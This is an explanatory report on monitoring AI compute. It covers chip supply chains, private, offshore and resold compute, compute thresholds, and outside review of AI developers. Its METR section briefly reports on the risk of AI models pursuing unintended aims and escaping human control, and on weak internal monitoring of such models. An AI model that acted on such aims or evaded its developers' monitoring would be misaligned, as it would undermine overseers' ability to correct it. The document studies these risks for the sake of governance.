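# Monitoring AI Computing Power: Private, Offshore and Resold Compute and the Assessment of AI Risk

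## Who makes, owns and rents AI computing power

AI developers build and run their models on specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. The computing power of these chips is called *compute*. Developers need it first for training, the long calculation that sets a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds), and then for inference, the calculation that produces each of the finished model's outputs. A workload is the job that a set of chips is doing at a given moment, which may be training, inference or something unrelated to AI, such as a weather simulation.

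People who assess AI risk are interested in compute because it is physical. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud companies could support regulation, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that hardware is easier to detect, count and withhold than the other inputs to AI development. Their argument holds only if somebody knows where the hardware is and who is using it. A chip usually passes through several companies between the factory and the user, and most of them know little about anyone beyond their own customer.

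### Amounts, speeds and chip ratings

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform each second, written FLOP/s.

The size of a training run depends not only on the number of chips but also on how long they ran and how close they came to peak speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) lists Colossus, the supercomputer built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and a theoretical peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s for operations on 16-bit numbers, or about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. Under the EU AI Act, developers take on extra legal duties for models above a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At peak speed, Colossus would reach that threshold in about 14 hours, and 1,000 of its chips would take about 116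 days. Both figures are minimums, because real training runs fall well short of peak speed.

US export rules rate chips individually. One of their measures is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A Colossus chip can perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The rating is based on what a chip could do, so it is the same whether the chip is training a model or sitting unused.

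### One chip's route from designer to user

Most of the world's AI compute runs on chips from Nvidia, a Californian company that designs chips but does not manufacture them. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) names the companies that do. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea produce the silicon wafers in foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. Contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, then assemble, test and package the product.

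At this end of the chain, a foundry holds the chip design and knows who ordered the wafers. It also has a legal reason to care who its customer is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the newest US export rule, describes a presumption that certain advanced chips fall under export control. The rule leaves foundries fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer lacks approved status. But a foundry does not ordinarily deal with the people who will eventually use the chip, and it has no commercial reason to ask about them.

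AI chips become harder to trace once they are sold. In its report to investors for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) separates direct customers from indirect ones. Direct customers include server makers, distributors and system integrators (firms that assemble complete installations), along with some cloud companies and AI developers. Indirect customers buy Nvidia's products through direct customers, often through more than one. In its annual report, Nvidia can only estimate that some indirect customers each account for a tenth or more of its revenue.

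Nvidia's accounts don't show where the chips go either. The company assigns revenue to countries by the headquarters of the direct customer, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. It assigned $27.0 billion of that quarter's $96.2 billion in revenue to Taiwan, where several of the big server makers are based. That 28 per cent share of revenue doesn't show what share of the chips is running in Taiwan.

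These are accounting conventions, and Nvidia's staff know more than the accounts show. Its engineers help cloud providers, and some of the enterprises that use the chips, design their systems. Nvidia probably knows least about modest orders that go through distributors. For those orders, the server maker or distributor knows the buyer's name and a delivery address but may hear nothing more after the goods arrive.

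The buyer installs the chips in a data centre and either uses them itself or rents them out as a cloud provider. Heim and colleagues note that a cloud provider has billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. They judge that it could probably use these to tell large-scale training from inference and to measure how much compute a job consumed. Without access to the customer's code and data, it could not establish what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. This assessment covers only what is technically feasible, and providers may never have tried to classify workloads in this way.

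When compute is resold, the provider bills the reseller and learns the user's name only if the reseller passes it on. Both large companies and small brokers resell compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, Microsoft obtains some of its compute from "neoclouds" (younger cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) and rents it to its own customers. In such cases, the chip passes from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a neocloud, to Microsoft and to a customer, who may in turn be selling a service to someone else.

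Nvidia sells chips to AI clouds and also rents computing capacity from them. By July 2026 it had committed $36 billion to these rentals. The clouds may withdraw that capacity and sell it to other customers who pay more, so the user can change without the chips moving.

### Owning, housing, renting and buying access

The word "have", as in "the company has 10,000 chips", covers four quite different arrangements.

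Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest of the so-called hyperscalers, together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue recently fell to about 55 per cent, from 59 per cent a year before. Fortune (2026) reported that they accounted for $49 billion of the $89 billion quarterly total, and smaller clouds, enterprises and industrial customers for the rest. Both trends can be right because Epoch AI counts the accumulated stock, including chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, while the revenue figures cover one supplier's new sales. If the shift in Nvidia's sales lasts, a larger share of the stock will end up with owners that outsiders find harder to track.

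Epoch AI points out that part of the compute people casually attribute to a technology firm may belong to a joint venture or to a company that investors set up to hold a single asset.

Chip owners can place their chips in a data centre that another company runs and pay it for space, power and cooling, an arrangement called colocation. Oracle works largely in leased data centres, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites Oracle's statement to investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on computing equipment and not on land and facilities. The landlord can estimate the scale of an operation from its electricity use but ordinarily cannot see what the chips are running.

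The landlord, tenant and guarantor of a single site can be three separate companies. In Pike County, Ohio, the energy company SB Energy is developing a campus that it will lease to OpenAI for 20 years. The campus will house about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, all of it Nvidia's. Nvidia has guaranteed part of OpenAI's lease and power payments, up to $105 billion.

In the third arrangement, renting, the provider owns the chips and the customer decides what to run on them. The basic version is called infrastructure as a service in US rules. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* adds that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts. A list of chip owners would therefore omit two of the companies that a regulator would most want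 to include.

Finally, a customer can buy access to a model that is already running. The customer's software sends requests over the network and receives answers, but the customer never chooses or controls the chips. The big cloud companies offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic this way. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider because the customer cannot decide what the hardware does. The customer knows which model it has paid for but may not know whose chips run it.

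### The five questions of visibility

Visibility means what an outsider can establish about the use of compute: who is using it, where, how much, for what, and with what results. Results include a model's scores on safety tests and its failures and accidents once people rely on it.

Public information on who makes, owns and rents AI computing power is uneven. Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements and other public sources, which they estimate covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity as of March 2025. About three-quarters of the computing performance in the dataset is in the United States. They caution that a system's location does not establish who is using it, since customers can use many of the machines remotely.

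Outsiders have to estimate who owns AI chips and how much computing power each company uses. Epoch AI estimates ownership of Nvidia's chips by dividing Nvidia's revenue among buyers, using analysts' figures, and checking the result against the buyers' reported spending on equipment. It does not explicitly model chips smuggled into China. Its estimates of use are even less certain. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the use of the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick), with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI has published its capacity in terms of electrical power, which makes its use easier to estimate. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips among its laboratory, its cloud customers and products such as search.

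Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories, so even a perfect account of the five best-known developers would not explain what most chips are used for.

Few people need all five answers in full, and they need them for different reasons.

| Question | Regulator | Buyer of an AI service | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | The user and the company that ultimately controls it | The supplier and the firms it relies on | The policyholder and the providers it depends on |
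| Where? | The country, which decides whose law applies | The countries where the buyer's data will go | The site, and which other policyholders depend on it |
| How much? | The total for a training run, or the capacity a customer rents | Enough to know that the service can meet demand | A rough guide to the scale of the activity |
| For what? | Training or inference, and of which model | Whether the buyer's data feeds further training | The activity that the policy covers |
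| With what results? | Safety tests and serious incidents | Performance and failures in similar work | Past losses and near misses |

The information a regulator needs depends on the rule it is enforcing. The US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies, as Morrison Foerster explains, to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. To apply it, an official must know who the customer's ultimate parent is and how much compute the customer receives. An earlier US rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, sets conditions for exporting certain chips to China, including that the company receiving them run know-your-customer checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. Enforcing that condition mainly requires knowing who the remote users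 are. An authority enforcing a compute threshold must separate training from everything else the chips were doing before it can add up the total.

The location of computing power matters to insurers in a way it seldom does to buyers, because fifty policyholders that look like separate risks may all depend on the same data centre.

### Private, offshore and resold compute

Three common arrangements make the five questions harder to answer.

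Private compute means chips that the AI developer or user owns and runs, so no outside provider observes their use. The term covers both a few servers in a hospital basement and the chips Google keeps for its own laboratory. Nvidia promotes "air-gapped" installations, which have no connection to outside networks.

Offshore compute is chips in a different country from the customer who uses them or the authority that wants to know about them. Officials are concerned partly because customers can now use advanced American chips remotely, through data centres outside the countries that face export restrictions, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

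Resold compute is computing power that reaches its user through one or more intermediaries who bought it from someone else.

Compute can be private, offshore or resold without being either of the other two. If Tarn Diagnostics, an invented company based in Lyon, buys 400 chips and runs them in its own building there, its compute is private but neither offshore nor resold. If it rents chips in a Norwegian data centre directly from a cloud company, its compute is only offshore. If it rents from a broker in Lyon that has leased chips from a cloud company in Marseille, its compute is only resold.

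These arrangements can be combined. If the broker leases its chips in Malaysia instead of Marseille, Tarn's compute is both resold and offshore, and Tarn may not know that anything has changed. Or suppose Tarn moves its own 400 chips to a building it has bought in Norway. They are then private and, to a French authority, offshore. The chips stand idle at night, so Tarn sells those hours to a broker, who rents them to a games studio in Warsaw. The chips now provide private compute to Tarn during the day and resold compute to the studio at night, and are offshore for both. Tarn could tell an investigator the broker's name and how many hours it sold, but the investigator would need the broker to name the studio and the studio to say with confidence what it ran.

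Some companies combine these roles. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, uses its data centres to develop its own models and, according to Epoch AI, rents out part of the capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

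## Privately owned clusters and what their owners must declare

Private compute is hardware that a company owns and runs for its own use, and it need not be secret. xAI's Colossus is one of the world's best-known data centres, and Pilz and colleagues have published estimates of its hardware cost ($7 billion) and power demand (300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households). Outsiders cannot tell from these estimates how many hours the chips spent on training last month, which model they trained, or how that model did in safety tests. Secret compute is hardware whose existence or location the owner conceals, and outsiders look for it by other means, such as satellite images of large sites.

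When a developer rents its chips, an investigator can check what it says about their use against the cloud provider's records. If the developer owns the chips, it holds the only records, which makes its statements harder to verify.

### Who owns the large clusters

Pilz and colleagues counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it stood on one campus, contained chips suited to training AI models and reached at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. They drew on company announcements, records of notable AI models and the Top500, a list of supercomputers to which owners submit entries voluntarily. They based the split between sectors on 470 systems. Companies owned about 40 per cent of the total performance in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20 per cent.

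The direction of that change is hard to doubt, but the exact shares depend on what owners chose to publish. The dataset covers about 15 per cent of the chips held by the largest companies and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Google's own chips barely appear because Google publishes little about where it installs them. Including them would presumably raise the companies' share further.

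Epoch AI's newer estimate of the five largest hyperscalers' share measures concentration among a few firms, so it doesn't directly update the 80 per cent figure. Neither number measures private compute in the strict sense, because both include chips that cloud companies own and rent to others. To separate private capacity from rented capacity, a regulator would need each owner to declare how much it keeps for itself.

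### What the compute thresholds require

In the EU, California and New York, the main duties for AI developers begin when they train a large model. Owning the chips does not trigger these duties.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception.

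California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning (further training on new material). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, with the same threshold, and its duties begin in January 2027. Both states also set deadlines for reporting incidents.

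An earlier American rule did apply directly to owners. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, and to give its location. Colossus's peak is about twice that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A company that owns a cluster of that size and uses it only for inference now does not have to declare anything under the three thresholds. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI after training, Ansari (2026) notes that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one addressed inference.

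Developers estimate their own training compute. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a developer may choose its own method as long as it believes the estimate is accurate within 30 per cent. The Commission can demand the supporting documents. California's law does not require developers to publish their totals, so an outsider may learn only that a company considers itself covered by the law.

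### Counting one training run in two ways

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a useful test because Meta published enough about it for anyone to do the calculation twice. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines.

The first method starts from the model. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts text. Each parameter takes part in roughly six operations per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's prediction, and about four more go into working out how to correct the error. The total is therefore

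6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second method starts from the machines. Meta used about 16,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose they ran for 70 days, or 6.05 × 10^6 seconds, at a utilisation of 40 per cent, meaning that they achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed. Then

16,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (6.05 × 10^6) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

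Either way, the model used nearly four times the European threshold and well under the Californian one. The match is closer than a round figure like 70 days would justify. Meta's documentation gives 30.84 million chip-hours, which is about 80 days on 16,000 chips and comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the same utilisation. The extra hours may include restarts and later stages of training. The difference is within the Commission's 30 per cent margin.

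The first method requires the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which many developers keep confidential. The second requires only operating records showing how many chips ran, how long they ran and how heavily they were used, so an auditor could apply it without seeing the model or its training data.

Outsiders cannot easily guess utilisation. From Meta's chip-hours alone, they could calculate only an upper limit of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which assumes that the chips always ran at peak speed. That limit is above California's threshold, so they could not have ruled out that Meta had crossed it. They would also need to know which number format the chips were using, because an H100's peak speed roughly doubles with 8-bit numbers.

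Meta trained Llama on its own clusters, so only Meta had the operating records. Auditing training runs may become harder if companies spread them over several sites, as Pilz and colleagues think they may do to get around limits on electricity supply. An auditor would then need the records from every site and a way to check that the list of sites was complete.

### A model that improves after training

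Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold, and then spends a year giving it better tools and more computing time for each answer. The model can now do much more, but its training total is still 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, collects examples of such improvements. A technique that uses more compute for inference helped a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model match larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Google's Big Sleep, a language model connected to a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software vulnerability.

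Restricted material can have a similar effect. A government could combine a commercial model with classified data on weapons or undisclosed software flaws, and the original developer could not have tested the result before release. Goemans and colleagues admit that the size of this effect is very hard to estimate because the people who hold such material do not publish their results.

These examples show that developers and users can change which model is better without more training, but not how far this can go. Goemans and colleagues accept that inference can replace training only within limits. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that relies heavily on inference. The hundredfold difference illustrates the problem and isn't based on an experiment.

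Ansari also cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. California counts fine-tuning, which covers some of these methods but does not address tools or inference. A developer that owns its chips can multiply the computing time behind each answer without any provider seeing the change.

### A hospital with its own server

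Suppose a hospital downloads Llama 3.1-405B and runs it on eight H100s in the basement to summarise patients' notes. At peak speed, the server would need about 40 years to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and inference doesn't count towards it anyway. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than any hospital will use.

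The thresholds don't require the hospital to declare anything, which seems right on the whole. It has not built a frontier model, and the danger to its patients comes from a wrong summary, which rules on medical devices and patient care are better suited to address. But Meta receives no record of how the hospital uses the model, and no cloud provider is involved, so only the hospital is in a position to notice if the summaries start to omit allergies.

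A criminal group could buy the same server and download the same model as the hospital, so no practical compute threshold would separate the two. Ansari rated twenty methods of monitoring and controlling inference, and found that commercial providers already had the underlying technology for fifteen of them in production. Those ratings apply to models that large providers host. Ansari treats local use of open-weight models as a gap in coverage, and points out that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model.

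### Regulating the model, the company or the use

The case for keeping compute thresholds is mostly practical. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so officials can identify it before there is a model to test. Few organisations can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, so most companies and nearly all universities fall outside the system. A compute figure is also easier to audit than a claim about what a model can do. Ansari concludes that thresholds remain useful as a first screen, and cites Pistillo and others, who defend them provided regulators add capability tests and monitoring after release.

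Sara Hooker, whom Ansari also cites, argues instead that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor consistent in direction. If she is right, a compute threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, no matter how carefully anyone calculates the compute.

One alternative is to regulate the company. This duty would continue while the developer improved a model, and could cover models that it never released. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. But a test based on company size would also make errors. It could miss a well-funded start-up that trains a very large model before it has much revenue.

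Regulating how models are used would work for the hospital, because a regulator could require it to check summaries and record failures whatever model it ran. But it would do little about people who download a model to break the law. Goemans and colleagues want rules for companies, systems, agents and cloud computing to supplement the regulation of models, though they concede that some of these rules face serious legal and technical barriers.

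It would probably be better to keep using compute to identify developers but attach the continuing duties to the company. A company whose model had crossed the compute threshold would then remain under supervision when it improved that model or built a smaller one. California has partly done this with its revenue test and its rule on internal models.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

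A regulator with a correct count of FLOP would still not know the results of the computation. Records from Anthropic's cloud providers, for instance, would not show whether its models behave safely. Outsiders have depended largely on what the company writes about itself to judge that.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of mid-July. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed that part of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

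METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because it judged the models not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from examples in the internal version, which Anthropic had left out of the public one, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

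A reader of the public report could not have reached that last conclusion. Even so, the reviewers had only Anthropic's written account. They could judge whether its argument was coherent and its evidence strong enough, but they had no independent way to find an incident that Anthropic had missed.

Anthropic then gave METR much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, sharing a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

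The public learned less from this access than METR did. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much is missing but can't check the reasoning that depends on it.

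### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require such access. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The embedded evaluators would be outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. In an earlier essay, from September, Amodei proposed that they verify safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

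This goes beyond Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed that at least one independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. It also goes beyond METR's October review, for which METR could only read documents. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and would not let compliance shield a company from being sued.

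Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal AI tools without waiting for a law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team also has company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

Amodei has compared the evaluators to the officials whom regulators station inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking regulation who heads the University of Wyoming's law school, rejected the comparison in September. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC article, quotes her as saying that bank supervisors can halt a line of business, restrict growth, force out managers and in extreme cases close the bank. The evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill thought that if the company also chose them and decided what they saw, they would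 look much like an internal compliance department.

Amodei's November outline addresses part of this, because it would give the government power to block risky training, so the government could act on the evaluators' findings. The outline is still only a proposal, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described its reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Hill also warned that constant supervision is expensive, which tends to favour large firms over smaller rivals, and that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses.

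Other critics doubt the evaluators themselves. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's conditions, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), include a ban on holding shares in the company under evaluation, but this ban does not cover social ties.

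Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so even a more independent auditor would have no agreed standard to audit against. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that other researchers can develop such standards. Both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain in November how to interpret much of what they saw, which supports Cotra's point about methods.

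Governments could also do the work themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a separate plan that relies on private assessors, said that there are only about five frontier laboratories and that a government team might be faster and more independent.

Methods do exist for counting compute. In an afternoon, an embedded team with access to operating records could calculate the compute used in a training run from the number of chips and the hours they ran. The team could also check how much of the remaining capacity went to inference. But Anthropic lists compute among the subjects too commercially sensitive to publish. Unless a law gave officials a right to the figures, they would have to accept the team's word that a developer had counted correctly.

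## Computing power located in another country

A legal right to see a developer's records is useful only if officials can enforce it against whoever keeps them. When the chips are abroad, the company that keeps the records may answer to a different government. Offshore compute often involves more than two countries, because customers and chip owners may have parent companies in other countries and models have users in still others. The chips' location therefore only partly determines which governments can enforce access to the records.

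### Five places and the laws that attach to them

An investigator looking at a rented chip needs to know the locations of the chip, the company that owns it, the customer, the customer's ultimate parent company, and the people the finished model affects.

The country where a chip is located has the most direct power over it. Its officials can inspect the building and check the customs papers. The owner's home government has a separate claim. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law lets a state regulate its own companies even when they act abroad. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

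The customer's home country can regulate the customer in the same way. China, for instance, bars its technology companies from moving private data out of the country. US export rules for AI chips also depend on a company's ultimate parent, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. Finally, a government can claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. The EU AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a company places on the European market, wherever the company trained it.

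Several governments may therefore have a claim to the same chip, and it may be that none of them can enforce it. Richardson and colleagues looked at 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, announced or built by late 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value, which the researchers used as a rough proxy for compute. They could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects. An official who wanted to reach a foreign data centre through its operator would often have trouble identifying that operator from public sources.

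### Three cases of lawful rental

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported how it had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies could not sell to China. According to PC Gamer's summary, Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, bought the chips from Nvidia and sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat bought them after securing INF Tech as a customer. The racks were in place in Jakarta by October, and lawyers cited by Tom's Hardware considered the arrangement completely legal.

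Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, judges that 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That is right for the largest models, but the cluster could still train a model that reaches the European legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Each chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster would reach the threshold in about 50 days and match the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B in a little over six months.

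Tencent's deal was larger and its terms are less clear. Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure, announced purchases of 15,000 Blackwell chips for Osaka and Sydney. It said that "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers" would use them, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Press reports in December 2025 identified the customer as Tencent. The Financial Times, quoted by Wccftech, reported contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of the chips and said that Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party. Some later accounts say that all 15,000 chips are for Tencent. When Barron's asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable.

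Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Chinese companies typically leased the capacity from non-Chinese owners. There is no single contract to examine for Alibaba and ByteDance, and the report does not give the number of chips.

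| Place | INF Tech | Tencent | Alibaba and ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Jakarta | Osaka and Sydney | Southeast Asia |
| Owner | Indonesia | Japan | Typically outside China |
| Customer | Shanghai | Unclear, because a third party stands in between | China |
| Ultimate parent | China | China | China |
| Effects | Finance and health; Indosat also expects tools for Southeast Asia | Unknown | Worldwide for Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download |

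All these rentals were lawful at the time. US rules restricted where a chip could go and who could receive it, but the Chinese customers received only the results of its calculations. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that its powers did not extend to cloud services. Tan notes that the Bureau could have attached conditions about remote users to its export licences for chips, but had not generally done so. President Biden's "diffusion rule" would have partly closed the gap, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. A US rule began to require licences for chips that serve large Chinese customers remotely only in November 2026.

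Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent in total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported, and would by itself raise China's supply of advanced compute by about 60 per cent. The upper figure is roughly all the compute on the world's rental market, minus the leading American laboratories' share. King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range.

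### What each government could have learned about INF Tech

American officials could have begun with Aivres. US exporters must keep records of their sales and produce them on request, so the Bureau could have learned how many racks went to Jakarta and who bought them. But exporters did not yet need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, so Aivres did not have to describe their use in a licence application. It could have named INF Tech only if it knew about the rental. Officials might also have hesitated to rely on Aivres. Its parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist, and The New York Times later linked its exports to servers that ended up in China, according to Eastern Mirror.

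The Indonesian government could have asked Indosat, which operates under Indonesian law and knew who the tenant was. The government and Indosat were already working together. NVIDIA's *Indonesia on Track to Achieve Sovereign AI Goals* describes a national AI centre, equipped with Blackwell chips, that the communications ministry is building with Indosat, Nvidia and Cisco. Indosat's records, like any cloud provider's, could have shown how much capacity the tenant used and perhaps whether it was training a model, but not the training data or test results.

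INF Tech had that information, and the Chinese government had the power to demand it. Only Chinese officials could therefore have answered all five questions of visibility, although they would have needed Indonesian help to inspect the racks. The United States had the strongest interest in the answers but could demand information only from the companies at the start of the chain.

The countries where people use INF Tech's models would have had the least information. If a clinic in Bangkok bought a diagnostic tool from the company, a Thai health regulator could ask the clinic for test results and stop it from using the tool, but would have no direct power over the servers in Jakarta or the developers in Shanghai.

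Officials may not know to ask about computing power used in another country. *Chinese AI firms ship hard drives abroad to dodge chip curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with 60 hard drives and loaded the contents onto about 300 rented servers. The Malaysian government was checking the story after it appeared in the press, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

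### Why companies go abroad

A company may rent computing power abroad because land and electricity are cheaper there, because it cannot buy the chips at home, or because it wants to avoid official attention. These motives can overlap, but regulators have reason to distinguish them, because a customer who came for cheap electricity will probably accept an identity check, while one avoiding attention will look for another provider.

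Price and electricity supply explain part of the data-centre boom in Southeast Asia. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were straining its land, water and energy supplies, and much of the business went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the border. The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025) reports that Alibaba's cloud division opened a data centre in Malaysia in the late 2010s to serve local companies, several years before the United States restricted AI chips. Microsoft, Oracle and Japan's NTT Data have also announced investments in Johor, according to Fortune (2025), although all three can buy Nvidia chips in their home countries.

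The evidence suggests that export limits, more than cheap electricity, led Chinese companies to train models abroad. The Financial Times's sources said that this training increased steadily after April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek, which had stocked up on Nvidia chips before the bans, continued training in China. Chinese companies were also moving inference, which is less demanding, onto Chinese chips. If cheap electricity were the main attraction, inference should have moved abroad too. A researcher could measure the effect of the export limits by comparing how much capacity Chinese and Japanese tenants rented in the same data centres before and after April 2025, but operators have not published these figures.

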